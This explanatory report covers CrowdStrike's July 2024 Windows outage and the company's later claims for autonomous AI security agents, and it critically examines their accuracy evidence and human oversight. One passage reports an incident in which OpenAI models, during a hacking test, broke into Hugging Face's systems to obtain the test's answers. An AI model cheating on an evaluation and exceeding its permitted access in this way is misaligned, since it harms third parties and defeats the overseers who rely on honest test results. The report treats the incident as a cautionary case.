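# CrowdStrike's claims for autonomous AI security and the lessons critics drew from its July 2024 outage

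## What is CrowdStrike, and what went wrong in July 2024?

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose software detects and blocks intrusions on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. CrowdStrike also sells Charlotte AI, which it presents as an AI security analyst. Some practitioners have since cited the outage as a warning about letting such systems act on their own.

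Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, gave the company's account to a US House subcommittee in September 2024. He said its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 US states, according to the transcript, *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). CrowdStrike led the market for endpoint security, the protection of laptops, desktops and servers, with a 17.7 percent share. A mistake by CrowdStrike could therefore affect many important organisations at once.

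Many of those organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of the team's work is triage, or deciding whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. If the attack is real, the next step is often containment, which means cutting a computer or an account off from the network. Speed matters because an intruder who has broken into one machine will usually try to move to a second. CrowdStrike calls the time this takes the breakout time, and it built its business on acting within that time.

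CrowdStrike monitors each computer it protects with a program called the Falcon sensor. The sensor records activity such as programs starting and files changing, compares it with known signs of attack, and can block what it finds. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and supports every other program. Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in user mode. If a word processor fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but if code in the kernel hits an error it cannot handle, Windows stops the whole machine and shows the "blue screen of death".

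CrowdStrike accepts that risk because a sensor in the kernel can see activity across the whole system and stop a malicious program before it runs, with little loss of speed. The sensor can also protect itself from intruders, who often try to switch security tools off. Meyers told the subcommittee that one criminal group, Scattered Spider, regularly gains access to the kernel to do this. The sensor's kernel driver (the component that Windows loads into the kernel) also starts early in the boot process, so it is already running when any malware tries to launch.

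### How one rule crashed Windows

CrowdStrike can change what the sensor does by releasing a new version with new code or by sending new detection rules from the cloud to sensors already in place. The company calls these rules Rapid Response Content, and it sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day. The update of 19 July was one of them. It changed only the data that the kernel driver read, not the driver itself, though news reports still sometimes call it a kernel driver update.

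Each rule follows a template that lists a set of fields, and an engineer writes the rule by giving a pattern for each field. When something relevant happens on a computer, the sensor gathers one value per field and passes the values to the Content Interpreter, the part of the sensor that compares them with the patterns. A pattern can be specific or a wildcard, which matches anything.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

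Nobody noticed the missing value for almost five months, because no test or rule had yet required the interpreter to read field 21. CrowdStrike's engineers had put a wildcard in that field in all 12 of their automated test cases. On 5 March the company ran a stress test using a rule that matched any possible value. That is a sensible way to put a system under load, but the interpreter doesn't need to fetch a value when the rule accepts anything. CrowdStrike released its first real rule for the template on the same day and three more in April. These worked, but they also had a wildcard in field 21, so their success didn't show that a rule requiring a specific value there would work.

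On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules for the template, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. Both had first gone through the Content Validator, a program that checks rules for errors. The validator could not catch the error because it compared the rules with the definition file, which wrongly listed 21 fields, so a rule that used all 21 looked correct.

The next time Windows notified one of the updated sensors about named pipes, the interpreter tried to fetch the 21st value. The sensor holds these values in an array of 20 slots in memory, each containing the address of a piece of text. The interpreter did not check the array's length, so it read whatever lay just past the end, an error called an out-of-bounds read. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, the value there was a number that did not point to valid memory. The code checked only that the address was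 not zero, so it accepted the number and tried to read from that address. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty rules, but normal error handling cannot catch this type of fault in the kernel, and Windows crashed.

Meyers offered the subcommittee a simpler picture: a chess player trying to move a piece to a square that is not on the board.

### The scale of the outage and the repair

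CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The rule affected Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes. Mac and Linux machines were not at risk, nor were Windows machines switched on after 05:27. The 78 minutes were only the delivery window, as Tokar (2026) points out in *The 21st Field*, though the figure is sometimes mistaken for the length of the outage. Withdrawing the rule did not fix computers that had already crashed.

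Microsoft initially estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included many large companies. Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage had affected a quarter of the Fortune 500 and caused $5.4 billion in losses.

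Repair was slow because the sensor had saved the faulty file to disk and loads its driver early whenever Windows starts. A crashed machine therefore tended to load the file again on restart and crash before it could download the correction. TechTarget reported at the time that someone had to start each computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that leaves out most added software, and delete the file by hand. For organisations with machines in remote places, that could mean waiting for a technician to arrive. CrowdStrike later supplied a USB drive that removed the file automatically, and from 22 July it offered a method that needed no one on site.

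By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the recovery was close to complete.

### Why every customer received the rule at once

A bad rule need not have become a global outage. CrowdStrike already used a staged rollout for new versions of the sensor, so that a fault would affect only a few machines. It installed each version on its own computers first, then gave it to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

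Meyers confirmed to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the Rapid Response Content update had gone to all customers in one session. Running an older sensor as a precaution did not help, because those customers received the new rules at the same time as everyone else and any sensor version from 7.11 on would crash.

The company gave two explanations for this. CrowdStrike wrote that it had released the rules because it trusted the March stress test, the validator and the earlier successful releases. Meyers also testified that the rules were configuration data, which the company "had not previously treated" as code. That description was accurate, but it was a poor guide to the risk, because a new rule could send the sensor's existing code down a path that no test had covered, as happened on 19 July.

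It also meant CrowdStrike did not run every new rule on a real sensor before release. The validator checked the rule's contents without running it. Loading it on a single Windows test machine would very probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

The danger was already known. Swalwell reminded Meyers that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had also caused blue screens in 2007. Symantec, he said, responded by releasing updates in increments, adding automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel. Representative Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, asked CrowdStrike in writing whether a lack of quality control had caused the outage. The company answered no and described its testing as rigorous. That answer is hard to reconcile with its own root cause analysis, in which most findings concern a missing or faulty test or check.

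### The fixes

CrowdStrike listed six findings on 6 August 2024 and attached at least one fix to each.

| What had gone wrong | Fix | Timing given by CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields in a template with the number of values the sensor supplied | A check when engineers build the sensor | In use from 27 July 2024 |
| The interpreter did not check the length of the array | A bounds check, plus a 21st value for the template | Check added 25 July; release to customers due by 9 August |
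| Tests used only a wildcard in field 21 | Tests with a specific pattern in every field | Done for all existing templates by 6 August |
| The validator assumed 21 values | A comparison with the number of values actually supplied | Due by 19 August |
| New rules did not each go through a test | A test of every new rule before release | In place by 6 August |
| Rules went to every customer together | Staged rollout, and customer control over timing | In place by 6 August, with finer controls to follow |

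The first four fixes deal with this error and similar ones. The last two matter more, because they limit the damage from errors nobody has thought of. In September 2024, Meyers described the new system as a set of concentric rings. A rule now goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to general release. Customers can assign different computers to different rings, hold sensitive systems back for longer, or refuse the updates. When Representative Troy Carter asked whether CrowdStrike could override those choices in an emergency, Meyers said it could not.

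Meyers acknowledged that a hospital that delays new rules for its most important systems also leaves those systems without the latest protection for a while. CrowdStrike has still kept releasing updates at the same pace, and it told the committee that it would continue to update as often as the threats required.

A year after the outage, CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* described a further change, Sensor Self-Recovery, which detects when a computer is crashing repeatedly and moves it into safe mode. This addresses the problem that had sent technicians from machine to machine. By then customers could also "pin" content, according to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*, which lists the ring-based distribution system among the completed changes. Both accounts rely on what the company said about its own product, so they are better evidence that the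 measures exist than that they would withstand another serious fault.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

All these changes left the sensor in the kernel. Several subcommittee members asked whether it had to be there. Meyers replied that programs can crash in user mode too, but agreed with Swalwell that such a crash may stop only one application, while a crash in the kernel can stop the machine. When Representative Laurel Lee pressed him, Meyers called kernel access the most effective method with Windows as it then stood, but did not call it the only one.

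Changing that depended on Microsoft, since security tools could leave the kernel only if Windows gave them the same information elsewhere. Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to plan this. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a new platform for partners including CrowdStrike. Microsoft also required the security companies in its partner programme to release their updates gradually, to one group of devices after another, according to SecurityWeek. Meyers had told Congress in September 2024 that he did not believe treating rule updates as code was an industry standard.

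The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It notifies a security product running in user mode of activity involving things such as files, programs and the registry (the Windows settings database), and lets the product block what it identifies as harmful. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), CrowdStrike's Falcon is due to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027. Two other companies, Bitdefender and Sophos, planned to release products by the end of 2026.

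By late 2026 the foundation was ready, but CrowdStrike's customers did not yet have a sensor that used it. The new version will not leave the kernel entirely. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, said that the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on". *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the transition by the eight companies on Microsoft's list as partial, though it should make them far less dependent on kernel drivers. A fault in the remaining kernel code could still crash a machine, so the staged rollout is the more important protection for now.

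### Whether AI launched the update

The Falcon sensor contains machine-learning models, so it was reasonable to ask whether AI contributed to the failure. In both its reports, CrowdStrike described Rapid Response Content as "separate and distinct" from the AI detection on the sensor. The models reach customers only in new sensor versions, and CrowdStrike did not release one on 19 July.

At the hearing, Green asked about the decision to send the rule out: "Did AI do that or did an individual do that?" Meyers answered that AI was not responsible and that the release had followed a standard process. He did not say which person or team had approved it. Green followed up in writing, asking how much CrowdStrike relied on AI or automation, rather than manual decisions, to update its products, and where exactly it used them. The company's entire reply, as printed by the House Committee on Homeland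 Security, was "The July 19 incident was not caused by AI."

The reply does not mention automation, so the hearing record does not show how much of the release process ran without a person. Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the rule had passed its pre-release test or had failed and gone out by accident. Meyers said CrowdStrike released the rule because it had passed.

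## What has CrowdStrike said about Charlotte AI and autonomous analysts?

Less than seven months after the outage, CrowdStrike began selling software that could close security alerts without waiting for a person. It was part of Charlotte AI, the AI security analyst the company had announced in 2023. From 2025 CrowdStrike presented Charlotte as a set of agents, AI programs that can work through a task in several steps and take actions as they do.

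### The announcements, February 2025 to September 2026

On 13 February 2025 CrowdStrike released Charlotte AI Detection Triage, which sorts alerts and closes those that pose little risk. The company trained it on past decisions by the analysts of Falcon Complete, its managed security service, and said it agreed with them more than 98 percent of the time. CrowdStrike also said the product worked with "bounded autonomy". The company's data sheet *Charlotte AI* defines the phrase: "Users define what gets automated, when, and under what conditions."

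Two additions followed on 28 April 2025. Agentic Response generates and answers the questions an experienced analyst would raise about an alert, such as how the attack began and where the intruder went next. Agentic Workflows lets customers add a language model's judgment to an automated procedure. In CrowdStrike's example, a workflow determines whether company policy calls for containing a device, then drafts messages to executives and technical staff. The names are a little misleading, since Agentic Response mostly investigates, while Agentic Workflows brings AI into decisions about containment. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that Charlotte AI now "responds autonomously within expert-defined guardrails".

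The biggest set of announcements came on 16 September 2025 at Fal.Con, the company's annual conference in Las Vegas. CrowdStrike began to call its whole Falcon product line the Agentic Security Platform and added a shared store of data that both agents and analysts could search. It also introduced seven agents. According to CrowdStrike, they do the following work:

- rank software weaknesses by how exploitable they are
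- analyse malicious files
- hunt for new threats
- summarise search results
- recommend and tune detection rules
- convert data between formats
- turn written instructions into automated workflows

With a further product, Charlotte AI AgentWorks, customers could build their own agents by describing them in plain language.

Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, said that the seven agents "reason, decide, and act with the judgment of an elite analyst". But in CrowdStrike's product descriptions, most of the agents analyse or prepare material, and none isolates a computer or locks an account. The detection rules belong to Falcon's log-analysis product, so they are not the kind that crashed Windows in July 2024.

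On 5 November 2025 CrowdStrike announced Charlotte Agentic SOAR, which coordinates the agents. SOAR stands for security orchestration, automation and response, and ordinary SOAR tools follow "playbooks" of steps written in advance. The new product lets agents assess the result of each step and choose the next one, "under analyst command". This makes it more flexible, but customers control only the range of actions the agents can choose from and can't read every possible action beforehand, as they can with a fixed playbook.

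SafeMind, announced on 1 September 2026, is a pair of AI models that CrowdStrike built with the chipmaker Nvidia. Red Tempest looks for ways to attack an organisation, and Blue Solano tries to close them. CrowdStrike supplies "harnesses", the software that runs the models and connects them to tools, and said that these can "autonomously act on risk". According to Alspach's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), the two models practise against each other in a digital replica of the customer's systems. CrowdStrike claimed that SafeMind detected more than leading general-purpose models and cost far less, but did not describe the tests. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI* noted that CrowdStrike had not announced a general release date or prices.

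A day later CrowdStrike said that customers could set the level of autonomy for each workflow, "from human-in-the-loop approval to fully autonomous execution". It cautioned that some of the announced features were still in development. Customers had been able to decide since February 2025 how far automated actions went, but they could now hand over more work.

### The self-driving analogy and "Security AGI"

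In a security operations centre (SOC) today, one analyst works on one threat at a time. At Fal.Con 2025, Kurtz described the goal as what he calls the agentic SOC, where one analyst directs many agents. *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC* (2025), a CrowdStrike essay under Kurtz's name, compares this to replacing the driver in every car with one remote operator who looks after a fleet.

Kurtz also adapted the car industry's scale of autonomy to security. *CrowdStrike's Agentic Pivot and George Kurtz's Security AGI Vision* (theCUBE Research, 2025) describes his version as follows.

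| Level | Name | What it means in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | People do all the work |
| 1 | Assistive alerts | Software points out possible problems |
| 2 | Partial automation | Software does some of the tasks |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | AI triages alerts and people supervise |
| 4 | High autonomy | AI carries out responses and human involvement is optional |
| 5 | Full autonomy | AI handles detection, triage, response and reporting around the clock |

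Kurtz put most security teams at level 1 or 2. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for safety. If an AI system misjudges an alert at level 3, a supervisor has a chance to notice before the mistake affects the customer's computers, but at level 4 the system may already have cut a machine off from the network.

Tech Observer's *CEO George Kurtz puts ‘agentic SOC’ at centre of AI security strategy* (2025) reported that CrowdStrike was aiming for level 5. The article drew on an interview in which Kurtz said that being first with a "fully autonomous SOC analyst" would be "the win" for CrowdStrike. The interviewer was theCUBE, a broadcaster and paid media partner of the conference, though it states that sponsors have no editorial control.

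Beyond the autonomous analyst, Kurtz named a more distant goal, "Security AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, but Kurtz's version is confined to security. SiliconANGLE's *At CrowdStrike Fal.con, CEO George Kurtz says AI can help* (2025) quotes a description of it as "beyond what a human can do", self-operating and always learning. That description is too vague for anyone to test whether a product has reached it. CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025) reports that, in the keynote, Kurtz called Security AGI a "destination" that the company would not reach "anytime soon" and said that no product about to ship had it.

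Analysts at the research firm Forrester, who attended the conference, were cautious about the nearer goal too. They wrote in *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025) that the seven agents "aren't autonomous now" and would take years to come close. CrowdStrike added the option of fully autonomous workflows a year later. This is a step towards Kurtz's goal, but letting one defined procedure run unattended is not the same as handing over an analyst's whole job.

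### What the company means by human control

Kurtz also promised that people would stay in charge. He argued in the essay that humans must command these systems because machines "don't have accountability" and will not have to explain their decisions to a board of directors. Security staff would remain the "human conscience of cyber defense". CrowdStrike likewise described its agents as "always under defender control".

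In the keynote, Kurtz gave a blunter reason for limits, comparing an AI agent to "an intern" with full access to the company's network. "That's scary," Kurtz said, adding that such agents needed guardrails and a record of what they had done. Kurtz was talking about the agents that businesses of all kinds were adopting. The warning helped to sell a product, since Kurtz was announcing the purchase of Pangea, which makes tools to protect those agents. But it applies just as well to security agents, which need wide access to do their work.

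An analyst can be both fully autonomous and, as Kurtz put it in the theCUBE interview, "controlled by the human" if control means setting goals and limits beforehand and answering for the results afterwards. Requiring a person to approve each action would not be compatible with full autonomy, because one person directing a large number of agents could not review everything they did. Customers can choose either arrangement under "bounded autonomy", so a buyer cannot tell from the phrase alone whether anyone will review a decision before it takes effect.

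By September 2026, Kurtz was treating human approval as more of an exception. SiliconANGLE's *George Kurtz says the AI control plane is CrowdStrike’s next security frontier* (2026) describes the aim as a level of automation "where the car drives itself". Kurtz accepted that a human might have to be in the loop "if something's really critical", but emphasized automating the most mundane tasks at the speed of an attacker.

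### Whether AI will replace analysts

In a keynote at Fal.Con 2025, Sentonas addressed the fear of job losses, saying that AI was raising the analyst's role and "not eliminating the analyst", according to CRN's *Why CrowdStrike Doesn’t See AI Replacing Security Analysts* (2025). Some of CrowdStrike's partners agreed. Chris Ebley of the security reseller Blackwood looked forward to agents investigating, writing up and closing false alarms without human involvement, because analysts get little satisfaction from that work. Chris Schueler, chief executive of the security provider Cyderes, called the idea of an "autonomous SOC" unfortunate and said it had fed analysts' fears. He preferred a SOC led by humans, which he took to be CrowdStrike's position, although Kurtz named the fully autonomous analyst as the win that same week.

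Forrester thought the message left something out. It expected security teams to need fewer people, especially in the entry-level jobs where analysts first review alerts. Experienced staff would be in greater demand, but newcomers would find it harder to gain that experience. This is compatible with what Sentonas said, since security teams can keep the analyst role while employing fewer analysts.

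CrowdStrike had already announced in May 2025 that it would cut about 500 of its own jobs, or 5 percent of its workforce. "AI flattens our hiring curve," Kurtz wrote in a memo to staff, which the company attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. He called the technology "a force multiplier throughout the business", but also attributed the reorganisation to growing demand and the expansion of sales and customer support. CrowdStrike planned to keep hiring, mainly for customer-facing jobs and product engineering.

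Kurtz did not say that AI had taken over the work of the 500 people, or that any of them were security analysts, so the memo does not contradict Sentonas, who was speaking about analysts in SOCs. But it shows that CrowdStrike's leaders expected AI to let a growing company hire fewer people, and a customer could apply the same reasoning to its security team.

Outside analysts doubted how much AI had to do with the cuts. CrowdStrike's revenue had risen 29 percent in the previous financial year, although it had made a net loss of $19.3 million. Neil MacDonald of the research firm Gartner said in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike cuts 5% of workforce after revenue jumped 29% last year* (2025) that more productive staff allow a growing company to hire fewer people, but don't require it to lay anyone off. Jeff Pollard of Forrester saw some "AI-washing", which means attributing cuts to AI when they have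 other causes.

### The argument from speed

CrowdStrike's main case for autonomy is that attackers have become too fast for people. Its evidence is breakout time, or how soon an intruder reaches a second machine. In February 2026 CrowdStrike reported that the average for criminal groups had fallen to 29 minutes in 2025, making them 65 percent faster than in 2024. The fastest case took 27 seconds. (In Alspach's transcript of Kurtz's 2026 keynote, an editor's insertion wrongly turns this into 27 minutes.)

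No analyst can read an alert, investigate it and isolate a machine in 27 seconds, so defenders who want to stop an intruder that fast have to let software act first. But that intruder was the fastest of the year. The average of 29 minutes is uncomfortable for a busy team, though it can leave time for an agent to investigate and a person to approve the response. The figures are a good argument for faster triage, and for automatic containment in some cases. They do not show that the software has to be an AI agent, since the Falcon sensor already blocks malicious programs by itself.

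In September 2026 Kurtz went further and said "breakout time is over". He said attacks now happened at "inference speed", the speed at which an AI model produces its output, leaving defenders "no time at all". His example was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the test's answers.

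Kurtz argued that most people had drawn the wrong lesson from the Hugging Face incident. Kurtz believed the company escaped serious damage only because the models were trying to cheat on a test rather than cause harm. Kurtz said the real gap was that "the attackers had frontier AI, and the defenders didn't", and presented SafeMind as the way to close it.

The accounts of the two companies involved support only part of this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face's security team and agents had "detected and stopped the activity" on their systems, which is hard to reconcile with Kurtz's claim that the defence made no difference. The defenders also had more than "no time at all", since the intruder spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Part of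 the problem was that, according to Kurtz, the warnings had not led anyone to page the administrators. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Kurtz was right that the defenders had trouble getting help from the strongest models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, and Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

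Kurtz's keynote did not mention that the incident also bears on his own plans. The OpenAI models had a narrow goal and pursued it far beyond what their operators intended. Anyone who gives an AI agent wide powers to defend a network has to guard against the same behaviour.

CrowdStrike knew the case first-hand because OpenAI had brought it in as an outside adviser on the incident. It also had a commercial interest in how people understood the case. The company measures breakout time from intrusions that its own staff track, publishes the results and sells products to stop such intrusions. According to Alspach's *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era* (2026), Kurtz told investors in August 2026 that recurring revenue had grown since Anthropic disclosed details of Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities. This commercial interest doesn't make the breakout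 figures wrong, but it is a reason to look beyond CrowdStrike for evidence that attacks leave people no time to approve a response.

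## How autonomous is Charlotte AI in practice, and how good is the evidence?

Charlotte AI is less autonomous by default than the announcements suggest. According to CrowdStrike's product page, *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, as of September 2026, Charlotte sorts alerts and recommends responses but takes no automated response actions unless customers configure it to. Whether they should depends on how often its verdicts are wrong, and CrowdStrike has published less about that than its headline figure of 98 percent accuracy implies.

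### From an alert to a contained machine

The process starts when the Falcon sensor detects something suspicious and raises an alert. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs to a triage model. The authors work for CrowdStrike, and their model is a research version of Charlotte's triage.

The alert record gives the suspicious program's name, its location and the command that started it, along with the same details for the two programs before it in the chain. It also shows how common the file is, which known attack technique the behaviour resembles, how the sensor responded, and how often similar alerts have turned out to be real. The model's input also includes any note left by CrowdStrike's threat hunters.

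One alert in the paper warned of process injection, in which malicious code hides inside a legitimate program, in this case PowerPoint. A standard Windows service had launched PowerPoint normally, the file was widespread, and 0 percent of such alerts were recorded as confirmed threats. The model classified the alert as harmless, and a second model gave that verdict a confidence score of 0.99.

In the product customers use, triage returns a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation to close or escalate the alert, and a written explanation. An analyst can then have Agentic Response investigate further. Up to this point Charlotte has not changed anything on the computer, although the sensor may already have blocked a program by itself.

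What happens next depends on the customer's workflows, which are steps that run when certain conditions are met. Suppose a company wants to contain any laptop for which Charlotte reports a real attack with at least 95 percent confidence. Its staff would build that rule in CrowdStrike's automation software and choose whether the containment step runs at once or waits for an analyst's approval. They could also leave that decision to a language model, as in the Agentic Workflows example from CrowdStrike (2025).

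An authorised member of the security team must configure and approve anything that affects the customer's systems, but can do so once, in advance, for every machine the workflow may isolate.

Charlotte also has permissions that limit what each user and agent can do, and spending caps that limit how much an agent can run. Logs record every action, and execution traces show the steps that led to it. Customers can return an agent to an earlier version if a change makes it worse, but this does not reconnect computers that the agent has already cut off.

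CrowdStrike is fairly cautious about autonomy in its own managed service. According to the company, Falcon Complete contains known threats by following playbooks its experts wrote, while its analysts keep authority over new or high-impact threats. CrowdStrike reports a median of one minute from detection to containment. Much of that speed seems to come from fixed rules, so a customer can have very fast containment without letting an AI agent make the decision.

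### What "98 percent accuracy" measures

According to CrowdStrike's footnotes, the advertised "decision accuracy" of more than 98 percent measures how often Charlotte agrees with Falcon Complete's analysts. Matching experienced analysts is a reasonable goal, but if both they and Charlotte mistake an attack for a false alarm, the mistake counts as a success.

The analysts' decisions may not be fully independent of Charlotte's either. Falcon Complete's staff use Charlotte's agents daily, and CrowdStrike (2025) does not say whether the analysts in the benchmark reached their decisions before seeing Charlotte's. People who see a plausible verdict first may be more likely to agree with it.

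A bigger problem is that one percentage combines two very different kinds of error. Suppose analysts correctly judge all of 1,000 alerts, 20 of which are real attacks.

| Imaginary tool | Real attacks dismissed | False alarms escalated | Agreement with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every alert | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches every attack but is somewhat overcautious | 0 | 20 | 98% |

The 98 percent agreement with analysts does not show whether Charlotte tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms. Charlotte clearly does not dismiss every alert, but a tool that did could agree with analysts as often as one that never missed an attack.

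Accuracy also depends on the mix of malicious and harmless alerts. Khanna and colleagues' results for a sample of 1,000 alerts imply that about six in ten were malicious, so a tool that dismissed every alert would have been right only about 40 percent of the time. CrowdStrike's footnotes do not give the mix behind its 98 percent figure.

To judge Charlotte, a buyer would need to know what share of real attacks it dismisses and what share of harmless alerts it treats as attacks. The first error can leave an intruder in the network, and the second can take a hospital's computer out of use if the machine is contained. Customers who automate only high-confidence verdicts would need both rates at that level of confidence, and the number of alerts that reach that level.

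### The 40 hours saved

CrowdStrike (2025) also said that Charlotte's triage saved customers more than 40 hours of work a week on average. It calculated this by multiplying the average number of alerts Charlotte triaged by five minutes, Falcon Complete's estimate of the time needed to triage each one. Forty hours is therefore equivalent to 480 alerts a week. At 98 percent agreement, Falcon Complete's analysts would have decided about 10 of those alerts differently, and the customer would not know which ones.

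The result depends heavily on the assumption of five minutes per alert. Khanna and colleagues wrote that an analyst spends about an hour reviewing each alert, though they may have meant a fuller review. At that rate, the same 480 alerts would take 480 hours. The calculation also leaves out any time people spend checking Charlotte's work.

CrowdStrike's other time savings are also hard to generalise. On its product page, the company claims 70 percent less manual effort in investigations and 90 percent shorter response times, but both figures are customers' own assessments. TechIntelPro's *CrowdStrike Accelerates Agentic MDR with NVIDIA for Faster, More Accurate Investigations* reported internal tests in which investigations by agents took 8.5 minutes on average and those led by people took "up to 48 minutes", which compares an average with a maximum.

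### A more revealing test

The research paper is more useful than any of these figures because it reports the two kinds of error separately. The researchers trained their model on 388,336 Windows alerts that analysts had labelled over eight weeks. They tuned it on 59,162 alerts from the next two weeks and tested it on 42,686 from the following week.

The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A second model, the calibrator, then uses that reasoning to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. The researchers needed the calibrator because a model that has written out its reasoning for a verdict almost always assigns that verdict very high confidence, whether or not it is correct.

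Analysts told the researchers they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98 percent of the closed alerts were harmless. The researchers set the confidence threshold to meet that target on the tuning data, but in the test week only 90.8 percent of the alerts the system would have closed were harmless. About 9 in 100 were malicious, compared with the target of 2.

The model and threshold were the same in both periods, but the alerts had changed. Khanna and colleagues concluded that such a system needs continued monitoring and periodic recalibration. A customer that tests Charlotte for a month and then lets it close alerts unattended would run the same risk.

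The system was more dependable when it identified attacks. Of the alerts it confidently called malicious, 98.9 percent were malicious, just short of the 99 percent target. It correctly identified 53 percent of all malicious alerts this way. On this evidence, acting automatically on a confident "malicious" verdict is safer than automatically closing an alert, though it would still disrupt some machines that had not been attacked.

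*Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a post about the research, leaves out the drop in precision. It reports that the system could close 64.8 percent of harmless alerts, up from 21.8 percent for a simpler model that gives a verdict without reasoning, and labels both results "98% FP precision". The 98 percent figure was the target. In the test week, the simpler model met it, at 98.3 percent, but the new system did not. The new system closed three times as many harmless alerts partly by accepting more mistakes.

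The system in the paper was 82.6 percent accurate overall, counting verdicts at every level of confidence. Charlotte's real accuracy may differ, since CrowdStrike presented the research as the direction its triage is heading, and the alerts behind the 98 percent figure may have been easier. Neither the paper nor the post explains the gap between the two figures.

The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the written explanations, which CrowdStrike presents as a safeguard. When the model got a training example wrong, the researchers gave an earlier version the correct answer and told it to write an analysis as if it had worked the answer out from the evidence. They then trained the model on the analyses that read as genuine. This is a sensible way to teach a model to cite relevant facts, but it also rewards explanations for sounding convincing, so an analyst reviewing a verdict should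 check the evidence as well as the argument.

Customers who build their own agents in AgentWorks may not get Charlotte's accuracy. CrowdStrike lets them choose the underlying model, and general-purpose models did poorly in the researchers' comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of them, recognised only 47 percent of the malicious alerts. Newer models may do better, but customers would have to test them.

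### Who checks the decisions

In addition to using a benchmark, CrowdStrike has Falcon Complete's analysts review and score Charlotte's decisions during real intrusions. The company uses the scores to correct errors and notice when performance is slipping. According to Underhill's *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (2026), Austin Murphy, who runs Falcon Complete, said the service samples the agents' decisions and checks whether a principal-level analyst, one of its most senior, would have done the same. Murphy described people as both "in the loop", taking part in decisions, and "on the loop", overseeing agents that act by themselves.

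Sampling works well for finding patterns of errors, but it catches an individual mistake only if that decision is in the sample. Murphy said CrowdStrike deals with more than 100,000 alerts a week. If agents triaged all of them and matched the analysts 98 percent of the time, they would still disagree with the analysts about 2,000 times a week. The number of disagreements CrowdStrike would find depends on the sample size, which Underhill's article does not give. A customer that runs Charlotte without Falcon Complete would need to do its own sampling, especially if its network has unusual software that looks suspicious to an outsider.

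Falcon has done well in independent tests, but these measure how well it detects attacks, not whether Charlotte correctly judges the resulting alerts. In AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection CrowdStrike 2025* (2025), Falcon fully passed 10 of the 12 steps of a simulated attack and partly passed the other two. It also correctly handled five tests that imitated harmless activity such as routine administration. CrowdStrike (2025) reported 100 percent detection and no false positives in that year's evaluation by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

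### SafeMind and the rules it writes

SafeMind, CrowdStrike's pair of attacking and defending models, goes beyond triage because it writes new detection rules. NVIDIA tested it with CrowdStrike in an isolated environment modelled on NVIDIA's own computing infrastructure. Each cycle had four steps:

1. The attacking agent chose a way in and tried it, while Falcon sensors recorded what happened.
2. The defending agent reconstructed the attack and looked for parts that the existing rules had missed.
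3. It wrote new rules and put them through a series of checks.
4. The rules that passed went into use in the test environment, and the attacking agent tried again.

The defending agent also received the attacker's own log of its actions, which a real intruder would not supply.

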